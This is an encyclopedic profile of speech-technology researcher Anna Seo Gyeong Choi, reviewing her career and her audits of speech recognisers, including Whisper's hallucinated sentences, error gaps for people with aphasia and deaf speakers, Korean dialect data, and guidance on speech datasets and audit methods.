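# Anna Seo Gyeong Choi: education, research and views on harm from speech recognition

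## Education, career and collaborators

Anna Seo Gyeong Choi is a researcher in speech technology and AI ethics who studies for which speakers automatic transcription fails, how to measure those failures and why they can be unjust. Choi studied literature and linguistics at Seoul National University and then information science at Cornell University. Choi sorts the papers in *Publications* under two labels, fairness in speech technologies and acoustic biomarkers, which are measurable properties of a voice that may indicate illness. Choi published an early article as Seo Gyeong Choi.

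Automatic speech recognition (ASR), or speech-to-text, is software that turns recorded speech into text. To score it, researchers take a human-made transcript of the same recording, the reference transcript (often called the "ground truth"), and count the differences. The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

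Choi (2024) worked through a small example in *Fairness in Speech-to-Text Algorithms*, the slides for a doctoral candidacy exam. The speaker says "How are you today John" and the software returns "How you a today Jones". The software has dropped "are", added "a" and replaced "John" with "Jones", which makes three errors over five words, or 60%. The formula weighs all three errors equally, though the wrong name would probably matter more to John than the extra "a".

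Much of Choi's work consists of audits, which are structured tests of a system or dataset. Her audits usually compare groups of speakers, such as people whose speech has many disfluencies (fillers, false starts, repetitions and self-repairs). In *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Choi and Choi (2025) imagine a caller trying to "re- refill my m- mother's blood, uh, blood pressure medication". A transcriber can keep the disfluencies (a verbatim transcript) or remove them (a non-verbatim one). This choice of transcription convention changes the software's word error rate (WER) even when its output stays the same.

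The problem is acute for people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage and makes it hard to produce or understand speech. Choi and co-authors take their recordings of aphasic speech from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people with aphasia and with comparison speakers. The sample in the exam slides had 551 interviews with people with aphasia and 347 with comparison speakers.

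### From Seoul to Cornell

Choi's CV lists two bachelor's degrees at Seoul National University, one in English and one in Hispanic language and literature, from March 2015 to February 2019. It then lists an MA in English language and literature from March 2019 to August 2021. Choi's homepage gives different dates (February 2015 for the BAs and August 2019 for the MA), but the CV is more likely to be correct because it gives start and end dates for each degree.

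Choi's MA thesis analysed lexical stress, the emphasis on one syllable of a word over the others, in Korean-accented and Spanish-accented English to tell the accents apart. Minhwa Chung chaired the committee, and Sunhee Kim and Yongwon Lee were its other members. From July 2019 Choi also worked in Chung's Spoken Language Processing Lab. An earlier CV, from Choi's third year at Cornell, describes the lab work as building large speech collections, leading transcription projects and developing a language-learning tool around speech recognition. Choi also co-authored a 2020 article, led by Kim, on building a collection of Korean conversations from emergency medicine. Choi had therefore spent two years making the kind of data used to train speech recognisers before starting to publish on problems with that data.

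Choi entered Cornell in August 2021 as a doctoral student in linguistics, working mostly with Mats Rooth and Sam Tilsen. According to Choi's personal page, Choi moved to information science at the end of the second year and kept linguistics as a minor. Choi had already become a research assistant to Allison Koenecke in that department in August 2022, together with Hilke Schellmann of New York University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia. The job was to run recordings of non-"standard" English through commercial speech-to-text services and compare word error rates by dialect, with hiring and healthcare in mind. A well-known 2020 audit led by Koenecke, which Choi's exam slides cite near the start, found error rates about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

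Koenecke chaired the doctoral committee, with Matthew Wilkens and Marten van Schijndel as members. Choi presented for the candidacy exam on 22 April 2024 and received a master's degree in information science that May. The slides included a plan to audit government speech data for six regional varieties of Korean, test recognisers on them and adapt models to the dialects. Choi had shown a poster on the data audit in 2023, but the later publication list has no article on Korean dialects. Choi spent most of the following two years on clinical speech and disfluency.

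Choi's CV gave May 2026 as the expected date of the PhD, but its completion is unconfirmed. The most recent dated affiliation is from the same month, when *Speech Prosody in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Choi, Partlan and colleagues, 2026) listed Choi at Cornell's Department of Information Science.

Choi's funding at Cornell came from a Sage Fellowship (2021), two grants from the university's social science centre (2022 and 2025) and a Microsoft grant of cloud computing (2023). In *Research Interests*, Choi puts total research support at more than $30,000. Choi's teaching at Cornell has covered introductory linguistics, elementary Spanish and introductory data science.

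### NAVER Cloud and the pronunciation of learners

Choi interned at NAVER Cloud in Seoul, part of the Korean internet company NAVER, from June to August 2024. Choi worked on pronunciation and Korean dialects for a transcription product, and on models for diagnosing impaired speech for another product. *Data-Driven Mispronunciation Pattern Discovery for Robust Speech Recognition* (Choi, Park and Oh, 2025) is the paper most closely related to this internship, and Choi and NAVER's Jonghyeon Park contributed equally to it.

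Their recogniser relies on a lexicon, a table of the sound sequences that count as each word. If a Korean speaker says "doesn't" with an *s* sound instead of a *z*, that pronunciation is not in the table. Myungwoo Oh and other colleagues had earlier added such variants using hand-written rules about how Korean and English sounds differ. Writing these rules requires a linguist who knows both languages, and the rules can't be used when the speaker's first language is unknown. The new paper was therefore an attempt to get the variants from recordings instead.

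The method starts with 1,000 hours of English speech from Korean speakers. A model trained on native speech turned the recordings into strings of sounds with no word boundaries. The researchers weighted Korean sounds up by a factor of 7.9 to raise the chance of catching non-native pronunciations. They then aligned each string with the standard pronunciation of the same sentence to work out which sounds belonged to which word, and added the resulting variants to the lexicon. They tried two alignment methods. One was a dynamic-programming algorithm, which looks for the set of matches and gaps with the lowest total penalty. The other used the attention weights of a neural network, which show what parts of one sequence the network draws on in producing another.

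| Variants in the lexicon | WER, Korean speakers | WER, other non-native speakers | Lexicon entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.56% | 17.16% | not reported |
| Hand-written rules | 8.59% | 15.60% | 336,882 |
| Dynamic programming | 10.35% | 17.71% | not reported |
| Attention | 8.71% | 15.89% | 35,204 |
| Rules and attention | 8.34% | 14.90% | 345,489 |

The abstract reports a 12.8% improvement for Korean speakers, which is the relative size of the fall from 9.56% to 8.34%. The hand-written rules alone account for most of it. Mining the recordings added a quarter of a percentage point. Dynamic programming did worse than using no variants. The attention result is more impressive because it nearly matches the rules with about a tenth of the entries and without anyone writing a rule. The relative gain was about as large for speakers of other languages, even though every mined mispronunciation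 came from a Korean speaker.

### Clinical speech at Pennsylvania

From September 2024 to August 2025, Choi was a remote visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, working on projects about autism, schizophrenia and neurodegeneration. The projects involved the university's hospital and the Linguistic Data Consortium, a Penn organisation that collects and distributes language data. Sunghye Cho, a linguist there, had already published with Choi in 2024 on Korean word frequencies and on classifying dementia from speech across languages.

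Researchers in this field often have only a few dozen patients, so they measure particular features of the voice and look for differences. In *Comparative Evaluation of Acoustic Feature Extraction Tools for Clinical Speech Analysis*, Choi, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools for measuring these features give consistent results. They ran the same recordings, from people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders and from healthy volunteers, through OpenSMILE (built for machine learning), Praat (for phonetics) and Librosa (originally for music), matching the settings as closely as the programs allowed.

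The tools agreed almost perfectly on percentiles of fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, with correlations of 0.962 to 0.999. They agreed poorly on the standard deviation of that frequency, and the correlations were sometimes negative. The standard deviation measures how much a voice moves up and down, and a flat, monotone voice is one of the signs that researchers look for in schizophrenia. Two laboratories could therefore study the same patients and report opposite results because they used different software. Formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, also differed between tools. The sample size is unclear because the published abstract lists 77 patients and 87 volunteers, whereas Choi and colleagues' conference slides list 33 and 38. The pattern of agreement is much the same in both.

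At the same 2025 conference, Interspeech, Choi and Cho co-authored a paper on Alzheimer's disease led by Chanwoo Park at Korea University. *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people describing a standard picture of a kitchen in which a child is stealing cookies. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper transcribed the speech, and a small language model, fine-tuned on other speakers, classified each transcript as coming from someone with or without Alzheimer's. The new element was a prompt that listed reasoning steps: check whether the speaker mentions things like the stool, the sink and the cookie jar, check for awareness of the hazards, and judge whether the account is coherent.

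The model correctly classified 75.0% of the 48 people in the test set without the reasoning prompt and 83.3% with it, a difference of four people. Replacing Whisper's output with human transcripts raised the figure to 87.5%, or two more people. The abstract reports a 16.7% relative improvement over methods without reasoning prompts, but that matches the increase from 75.0% to 87.5%, which involves changing both the prompt and the transcripts. On Whisper's transcripts, the prompt alone gives a relative improvement of 11.1%. On human transcripts, it added only two correct classifications (83.3% to 87.5%). The sample is too small for any of these differences to be reliable, but the paper gives a small indication of how recognition errors can affect a diagnosis.

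For the 2026 paper on schizophrenia, Choi and colleagues filtered recordings to make the speech unintelligible while preserving its pitch and rhythm. They played two 15-second clips from each of 25 people to 33 raters. Fifteen of the speakers had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder and 10 did not. The raters marked on a four-point scale how likely each speaker was to have the disorder. Their average ratings classified 20 of the 25 speakers correctly, or 80%. Individual raters were right 66% of the time on average, and those with more clinical experience did no better. A classifier trained on acoustic measurements also reached 80% accuracy when tested on speakers held out from a larger group of 251.

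Both 80% figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers chose the cut-off for the average rating using the same 25 speakers they then scored, and the classifier was the best of 32 combinations of features and algorithms. Since 162 of the 251 people were healthy, a program that always answered "healthy" would be right about 65% of the time. The listening test also confounded sex with diagnosis, which the paper does not discuss. Seven of the ten healthy speakers were women, compared with three of the fifteen patients, and the filter preserves pitch. A listener who called every man a patient and every woman healthy would have got 19 of 25 right. There is no evidence that the raters did this, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

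### Rev AI and Kotoba Technologies

In May 2025 Choi became a speech science intern at the transcription company Rev AI, working on models with separate verbatim, non-verbatim and legal modes for handling disfluencies. With several modes, one recording has several correct transcripts, an idea that recurs in Choi's later papers on evaluation. In September 2025 Choi also began working on Korean text-to-speech as an external collaborator with Kotoba Technologies. The CV lists both posts as current, but its latest entry is from September 2025.

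### Collaborators

Choi works on the audits mainly with Koenecke, Schellmann, Sloane and Katelyn Mei of the University of Washington. Their best-known paper is the 2024 study of Whisper's hallucinations, which are text in a transcript that nobody spoke. They have since written about how to run audits, using aphasia as the test case. Koenecke also worked with Choi on the 2023 guidelines for documenting speech datasets, on which Choi and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos were equal first contributors.

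Cho is Choi's constant collaborator on clinical work. Sunny Tang, a psychiatrist at the New York health system Northwell, shared the senior role with Cho on both schizophrenia papers. Iris Nowenstein worked with Choi and Cho on an ethics checklist for collecting speech from vulnerable patients.

Anna Choi writes on philosophy with Hoon Choi, and they argue that systematic misrecognition of some kinds of speech is a form of disrespect. She works with Maria Teleki and James Caverlee on what a transcript should contain. Teleki and Anna Choi were equal first authors of SpeechSpectrum, a proposal to let users choose how closely a transcript follows the speech. Hoon Choi joined the three of them on a paper against scoring speech recognisers by a single reference transcript. Outside speech research, Teleki led an audit of how American universities govern AI, with Anna Choi and Caverlee among the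 authors.

Choi is preparing a benchmark called ClinSpeech with Papakyriakopoulos, Koenecke and Alessandro Fabris. It would combine the clinical and fairness work by testing how fairly speech recognisers perform for different groups of patients in clinical conversations.

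## Tests of how AI systems handle different speakers

Choi's most widely reported finding is that OpenAI's Whisper sometimes hallucinated whole sentences. Choi and four colleagues noticed this while testing how well commercial recognisers transcribed people with aphasia. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found such hallucinations in roughly 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. Koenecke led the paper, and Choi and Mei contributed equally.

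### Whisper's invented sentences

The researchers took nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, covering 437 people, and cut them into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. Of these, 5,335 came from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from comparison speakers. The team ran each segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023, using the default settings with the language set to English.

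Running the audio through Whisper twice made hallucinations easier to find, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly correctly both times, but in April it added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program flagged segments where the two outputs differed by several words and were longer than the reference transcript. The researchers then checked the flagged segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187.

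This method misses any hallucination that came out the same both times, and the team left out text in the wrong language, so the true rate was probably higher. Hallucinations appeared in 187 of 13,140 segments (1.4%), which the paper wrongly reports as 1.4% of transcriptions. Each segment was transcribed twice, and 312 of the 26,280 transcriptions (1.2%) contained a hallucination.

The researchers sorted the 312 hallucinations by content. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. What the paper calls false authority, such as a web link or phrases typical of YouTube videos, appeared in 8%. Some hallucinations fell into more than one group, and 38% had at least one of these "explicit harms". When one speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked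 stroller". When another said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it added "Thank you for watching!" Both examples count towards the 38%, which measures how often worrying text appeared, not how many people were harmed.

### Aphasia, pauses and the question of cause

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from comparison speakers. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019) and remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, race and education. The p-value may be too low, because each person contributed about 30 segments and the test appears to treat segments as independent.

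People with aphasia often take long pauses. Voice-detection software found no voice, or only a very weak one, in 41% of the average aphasia segment and 15% of the average comparison segment. Segments with hallucinations had a higher non-vocal share than the rest (29% against 26%), mostly because a larger share of them came from speakers with aphasia. Within each group the difference is small (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for comparison speakers).

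In the main regression, which accounts for demographics, aphasia and the number of words, a larger share of non-vocal time predicted hallucination. That share was not a significant predictor in two further models in the appendix by Koenecke and colleagues. The number of non-vocal seconds, however, was significant in all four models that included it.

The paper proposes that Whisper works too much like a text generator, and that background noise during a pause sets it off. The measurements fit this explanation but don't test it. One result in the appendix suggests that pauses are only part of the story. When the researchers also matched segments on non-vocal share and speaking speed, speakers with aphasia still got more hallucinations. (The appendix prints the rates as 0.02% and 0.006% of 2,352 segments, which would be less than one segment, so it presumably means 2% and 0.6%.)

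*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on cause, because the researchers changed the audio themselves. Small edits, such as adding seconds of silence, induced 85 hallucinated transcriptions for speakers with aphasia and 65 for comparison speakers. Silence therefore probably helps trigger hallucinations, though the results don't establish what in Whisper's design or training makes it vulnerable.

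*Careless Whisper* also links the YouTube phrases to press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. These reports are weak support for the link because they concern GPT-4's training data, not Whisper's.

### OpenAI's response and hospital use

Whisper improved before the paper came out. In spring 2023, the 187 segments produced hallucinations in 312 of 374 transcriptions. When the researchers reran the segments that December, only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance can't explain the drop, which Koenecke and colleagues attribute to an update to Whisper in late November.

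"Careless Whisper" found no comparable hallucinations from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But it tested those services only on audio segments where Whisper had failed, and they might fail on others. The later audit by Mei and colleagues was a fairer test because it didn't choose audio based on Whisper's failures. It used transcripts from October 2023 and again found hallucinations only in Whisper. At least 0.9% of files had one, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia.

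An Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), brought the finding to a wide public. Schellmann also co-wrote the academic paper, so the article is not an independent check on the research. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company appreciated the findings and was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI already advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

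Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company said that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

Burke and Schellmann also quote much higher rates than 1%. A University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. Both figures can be right, because a meeting lasts far longer than a ten-second segment. If every ten seconds had an independent 1.2% risk of hallucination, a ten-minute recording would have about an even chance of containing at least one. The AphasiaBank study did not test long recordings, so this is only a rough estimate.

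### Hallucination in newer models

Since 2025, researchers have often tested recognisers on recordings without speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is a hallucination. Word error rate can't be calculated for these recordings because the correct transcript has no words to divide by. Barański and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* and listed Whisper's most common hallucinations so that software could filter them out. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites the hallucination rate they found for Whisper large-v3 as 40.3%.

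*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than twice that rate for the same version on a different set of sounds, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the test.

The problem is no longer limited to OpenAI's models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), named for whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, tested several newer speech recognisers on noise. Three of them produced text for at least a quarter of the noise files.

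| Study | System | Audio | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, April–May 2023 | Interviews | 1.2% |
| Mei and colleagues | Whisper, October 2023 | Interviews | at least 0.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | No speech | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | No speech | 86.9% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
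| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | Noise | 29.3% |

The high rates in the lower rows come from clips without speakers. Ordinary recordings contain mostly speech, so these rates don't mean that recognisers have become worse since 2023. They also don't show whether newer models still hallucinate more for people with aphasia.

Several groups have reduced Whisper's hallucinations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting hallucinations on non-speech audio by over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish hallucinations, and shifted that activity while the model ran. This lowered the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly raised the word error rate.

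Fixing Whisper's hallucinations may not be enough, since developers also use its transcripts to train other speech recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names two of these, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, which is from Choi's collaborator Kotoba Technologies. Such models don't necessarily hallucinate as much as Whisper does. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less on long recordings.

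### Deaf and hard of hearing speakers

For deaf speakers, ordinary recognition errors are the larger problem. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon, Microsoft, Google Chirp and Whisper on 24 d/Deaf and hard of hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers. (Lower-case "deaf" refers to hearing loss and capitalized "Deaf" to a cultural identity.) Robin Zhao and Choi were equal first authors. The article first appeared in *The Laryngoscope* in 2024. Choi presented the results in April of that year, so the tests were done by then.

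The word error rate across the four services averaged 52.6% for the deaf and hard of hearing group and 5.0% for the hearing group. Choi's exam slides give the first figure as 52.7%, but this is only a rounding difference, since the four rates on the slides average 52.65%. Whisper had the lowest error rates for both groups, at 45.2% and 3.8%. Microsoft had the highest for the deaf and hard of hearing group, at 57.3%.

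The number of recordings is unclear. The slides list 484 files, but their group counts of 291 and 153 add up to 444. The published abstract gives 850 files and doesn't divide them by group. The error rates barely changed between the two versions, so these discrepancies probably matter little to the main result.

Error rates varied widely around the average. The rate was 9.5% for speakers with highly intelligible speech, which the researchers call comparable to the hearing group's rate. It was 46.6% for those with medium intelligibility and 85.9% for those with low intelligibility. People who lost their hearing before learning to speak had a rate of 80.5%, compared with 37.1% for those who lost it later. The rate was 70.2% for people who communicated mainly by sign language and 19.7% for those who used only speech.

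The study split only 24 people into two or three groups for each comparison, so a few unusual speakers could change these figures considerably. The categories probably overlap too, since someone deaf from birth is more likely to sign and to have less intelligible speech. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the three. But the main gap is tenfold and appears in all four services, so the small sample is unlikely to explain it.

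The recordings come from Mendel, Lee and colleagues (2017), *Corpus of deaf speech for acoustic and speech production research*, in which adults read standard passages aloud. Reading keeps vocabulary and grammar the same for everyone, so the gap must come mostly from how the speech sounds. But people don't talk to a doctor or a phone in prepared sentences, so the error rates in conversation could be quite different for both groups. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), which adapts a recogniser to individual deaf and hard of hearing speakers, still describes leading models as struggling with their speech.

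### Korean dialect recordings

An audit can also start with the data that developers use to train a recogniser. In 2020 South Korea's science ministry released DataDam, a collection of speech in five regional dialects, with about 3,000 hours for each. In a 2023 conference poster, *Auditing Korean Speech Datasets for Dialectal Fairness in Speech-to-Text Applications*, Choi and Koenecke asked whether the recordings represent the dialects well.

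The study used two measures, perplexity and dialect density. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text, and it should be higher for dialects further from the standard Korean that the model was mostly trained on. Dialect density is the share of words in an utterance that have known dialect features. As expected, Jeju, the most distinctive dialect, scored high on both and Chungcheong scored low. Gangwon should have scored close to Chungcheong but scored high on both.

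A likely explanation is that Gangwon speakers read prompts in their monologues instead of talking freely, and the prompts seem designed to bring out dialect features. A recogniser trained on these recordings might learn an exaggerated version of the dialect.

Choi and Koenecke also found mistakes in 57 of 500 randomly chosen transcripts, or 11.4%. Such mistakes could damage both training and testing. In testing, a recogniser that transcribes a sentence correctly would be marked wrong wherever the reference transcript is wrong. They didn't test a recogniser for the poster, so the harm to dialect speakers is a prediction.

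### Dialect in written questions

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied written text rather than speech. They asked whether language models answer a question less accurately when its grammar follows a dialect. Two of the five authors work at Apple, which funded the study.

The researchers started with three sets of multiple-choice questions: BoolQ (real Google queries), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects). A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions using grammatical rules from six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". The answers stayed in standard American English. The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which are all small and now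 well behind the best systems.

The abstract reports accuracy reductions of up to 20%, but this counts only questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall. Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, and any change of wording might lose them. The results for Singaporean English on MMLU illustrate the problem:

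| Model | Change on all rewritten questions | Change on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.0 points | −21.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 points | −10.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.8 points | −11.2 points |

Gemma lost more than a fifth of its correct answers but gained about as many new ones, so its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%. The 21.6-point drop is therefore stronger evidence that its answers are unstable than that speakers of Singaporean English are at a disadvantage.

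The overall comparison is also flawed. Its largest drop, 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on Chicano English in MMLU, comes from comparing a score on 6,772 rewritten questions with a standard-English score on 11,672 questions. The model scored 65.4% on the rewritten questions and still correctly answered 95.2% of those it had gotten right in standard English. Its standard-English score on the same questions was therefore at most 68.7% (65.4 ÷ 0.952), so the real drop is at most 3.3 points.

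The comparison is more reliable for Singaporean English because the program changed nearly every question. All three models scored 3.1 to 5.6 points lower on BoolQ. The dialect seems to have a real but modest effect, at least on these models.

The grammar results also suggest that the loss of accuracy depends partly on the grammar rule, not only on random instability. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, but moving a prepositional phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models. Three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied: "it" used for "there", a missing form of "to be", and "y'all". These percentages again cover only questions the models first answered correctly, and they don't mean that the three rules explain the whole dialect gap.

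Rewriting questions by rule lets researchers compare the same question in different grammar, but a program's version of a dialect may not match what a speaker would type. The effect on real users could be larger, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's imitation of it. An earlier benchmark, *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), also found that models did significantly worse on reasoning tasks in African American English.

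### From a test to a product in use

These comparisons are a good way to show that a particular version of a system fails some people more than others. That is enough to challenge a company's claim that its product works for everyone, and one clear demonstration can justify a repair. The size of a gap generalizes less well because it depends on the recordings and, for word error rate, on the transcription convention. It can also go out of date quickly, as the December 2023 rerun of Whisper showed.

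Of the 437 people in *Careless Whisper*, 390 were white and 27 were African American. Whisper hallucinated in only about 1% of segments, so 27 speakers were too few to tell whether it did so more often for Black speakers.

The consequences for users are even less certain. Koenecke and colleagues describe how an invented violent sentence could keep someone from getting a job if an employer transcribes video interviews and lets software score the candidates. They didn't observe this happening. Researchers would need the original recordings, the transcripts and the hiring decisions to find out how often it does.

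Companies may not keep that evidence. Nabla's tool erased the audio of medical visits for "data safety reasons", according to its chief technology officer. A clinician could still correct a note from memory, but nobody could later check the note against a recording of what the patient had said.

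## Guidance for collecting speech data and running audits

Some flaws in these tests, such as the mistakes in the Korean dialect transcripts, existed before anyone ran a recogniser. Choi and co-authors have written guidance for people who make speech datasets and auditors who later use them.

### Datasheets for speech

A datasheet is a document that explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and how others may use it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry. The questions in their datasheets are meant for any kind of data, so they leave out much that matters for speech. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) added 28 speech-specific questions in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*. Six of the eight authors worked at Sony AI.

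The team found 432 speech datasets in three online repositories and kept 220 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. They also read 178 studies on fairness and diversity in speech technology. Fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only 3% included non-binary speakers. The team asks dataset makers to say who is in the recordings and why. They don't ask for every dataset to be balanced, because that would penalise researchers who record minority varieties, which takes a lot of time and labour.

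They then tried to complete the datasheet for five popular datasets. Three of these label accents in incompatible ways. Speakers in Common Voice describe their own accent, while VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speech, uses country of origin. LibriSpeech, made from audiobooks, bases the label on how accurately a standard-English recogniser transcribes the speaker. This makes the LibriSpeech label circular for an audit, because finding that recognisers do badly on accented speech proves little if "accented" already means that a recogniser did badly.

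The new questions on dialect cover how each group is defined, how the makers assigned speakers to it and how many speakers it has. The questions on recording conditions cover microphones, settings and background noise, including any noise the makers removed. Noise is a fairness issue because poorer neighbourhoods tend to be louder, so a team that discards noisy recordings may be excluding poorer speakers.

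Dataset makers should also say how they trained their transcribers and how well the transcribers knew the dialect. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a study of German that traced more than 15% of recognition errors to mistakes in the reference transcript. Makers should state whether they removed private details from the transcript, the audio or both, since many remove a name from the text but leave it audible in the recording. Of the five popular datasets, only CORAAL, a collection of African American speech, had clearly specified redactions.

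Another question is about the transcription convention. When a speaker pronounces a word unusually, two Korean government collections give both a standard and a phonetic spelling, but in opposite orders. Anyone combining the collections has to convert one to match the other first.

### How cleaning a transcript changes the score

Auditors face the same problem when they calculate word error rate. They usually "clean" the software's output and the reference transcript first, but rarely test whether cleaning them differently would change the result. Mei and colleagues call this the first of three pitfalls in speech recognition audits. The other two are treating a varied group as uniform and relying on word error rate alone.

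An example in Choi's exam slides shows how much cleaning the reference transcript can change the error rate. A speaker with aphasia says "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um" and then "ball they were having a ball". If the software returns only "He wanted to, they were having a ball", it has dropped 7 of the 15 words the speaker said, an error rate of 47%, but it has made no errors when measured against a fully cleaned reference.

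Mei and colleagues applied these steps to transcripts from six commercial services, covering 321 people with aphasia and 216 comparison speakers. The last column gives the difference in average word error rate between the two groups, from the service with the smallest gap to the one with the largest.

| Removed so far | What remains | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 15 words | 14–36 |
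| Fillers | H- h- he he wanted to, they were, ball they were having a ball | 10–16 |
| Fragments as well | He he wanted to, they were, ball they were having a ball | 8–14 |
| Repeated words as well | He wanted to, they were, ball they were having a ball | 9–13 |
| Repeated phrases as well | He wanted to, they were having a ball | 9–13 |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect of disfluencies. Removing fillers cut Rev AI's error rate for comparison speakers from 42% to 10%, but people without aphasia don't use fillers often enough to explain a drop that large. The uncleaned scores most likely also included errors from formatting, such as punctuation and Rev AI's speaker labels. From the second row on, more cleaning narrows the gap by a few points but doesn't come close to removing it.

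Cleaning can also change which service looks better. For speakers with aphasia, Microsoft beat AssemblyAI by two points when the researchers removed only fillers, but lost by two points after full cleaning. Mei and colleagues write that Amazon overtook Whisper after full cleaning, but their table has the opposite order, with Amazon ahead when only fillers are removed and Whisper ahead after full cleaning.

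### Broad groups, default settings and single metrics

The average error rate was 7% for comparison speakers, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short sentences and struggle to produce words. Across types of aphasia, it ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild type, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper was third best of the six services for anomic aphasia and the worst for global aphasia, so some people could choose the wrong service if they relied on a single ranking.

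The true gap for severe aphasia is probably larger, because the researchers discarded every segment that contained an unintelligible word. This makes sense for scoring, since nobody can transcribe such a word correctly, but it also removes some of the hardest speech.

The choice of settings mattered even more than the cleaning, though it isn't one of the three pitfalls. In the first run, the default models had error rates of 57% for Google and 79% for Microsoft. Microsoft's default treated a long silence as the end of the recording and stopped transcribing. The team switched to better models from both companies, which brought their error rates into line with the others. The switch was fair to the companies, but a customer who kept the defaults would have had much worse transcripts. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, describe a general form of this problem,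 in which systems assume the pauses of typical adult conversation and cut off people who pause for longer.

The third pitfall concerns word error rate, which counts all errors equally. Mei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures, including the hallucination rate. All six services did worse for speakers with aphasia on each of nine further measures, so the study's main finding doesn't depend on the metric. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) also argue that word error rate hides the burden on marginalised and atypical speakers, which they call a "diversity tax".

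The appendix also weakens the case that silence triggers Whisper's hallucinations. In the experiment with edited recordings, adding loud noise throughout a recording and cutting it short each had a significant effect, but adding ten seconds of silence did not. The difference between speakers with and without aphasia wasn't significant for any of the edits.

### Who decides what counts as an error

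An auditor who has to choose one reference transcript could ask the speakers which they prefer. Mei and colleagues trained in how to communicate with people with aphasia and obtain meaningful consent, then surveyed seven members of a Boston University aphasia group. All six who answered the question about transcripts chose the fully cleaned version, saying it best reflected what they had meant to say. The team used that version for the rest of the audit.

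Sloane, Schellmann, Mei, Choi and Koenecke (2026) argue for this approach in *The case for stakeholder-driven AI auditing in automatic speech recognition*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In their aphasia audit, users take part before the scoring because their preferences determine what the software should have written. Comparing error rates alone can show that a service drops repeated words, but not whether the speaker would want them in the transcript.

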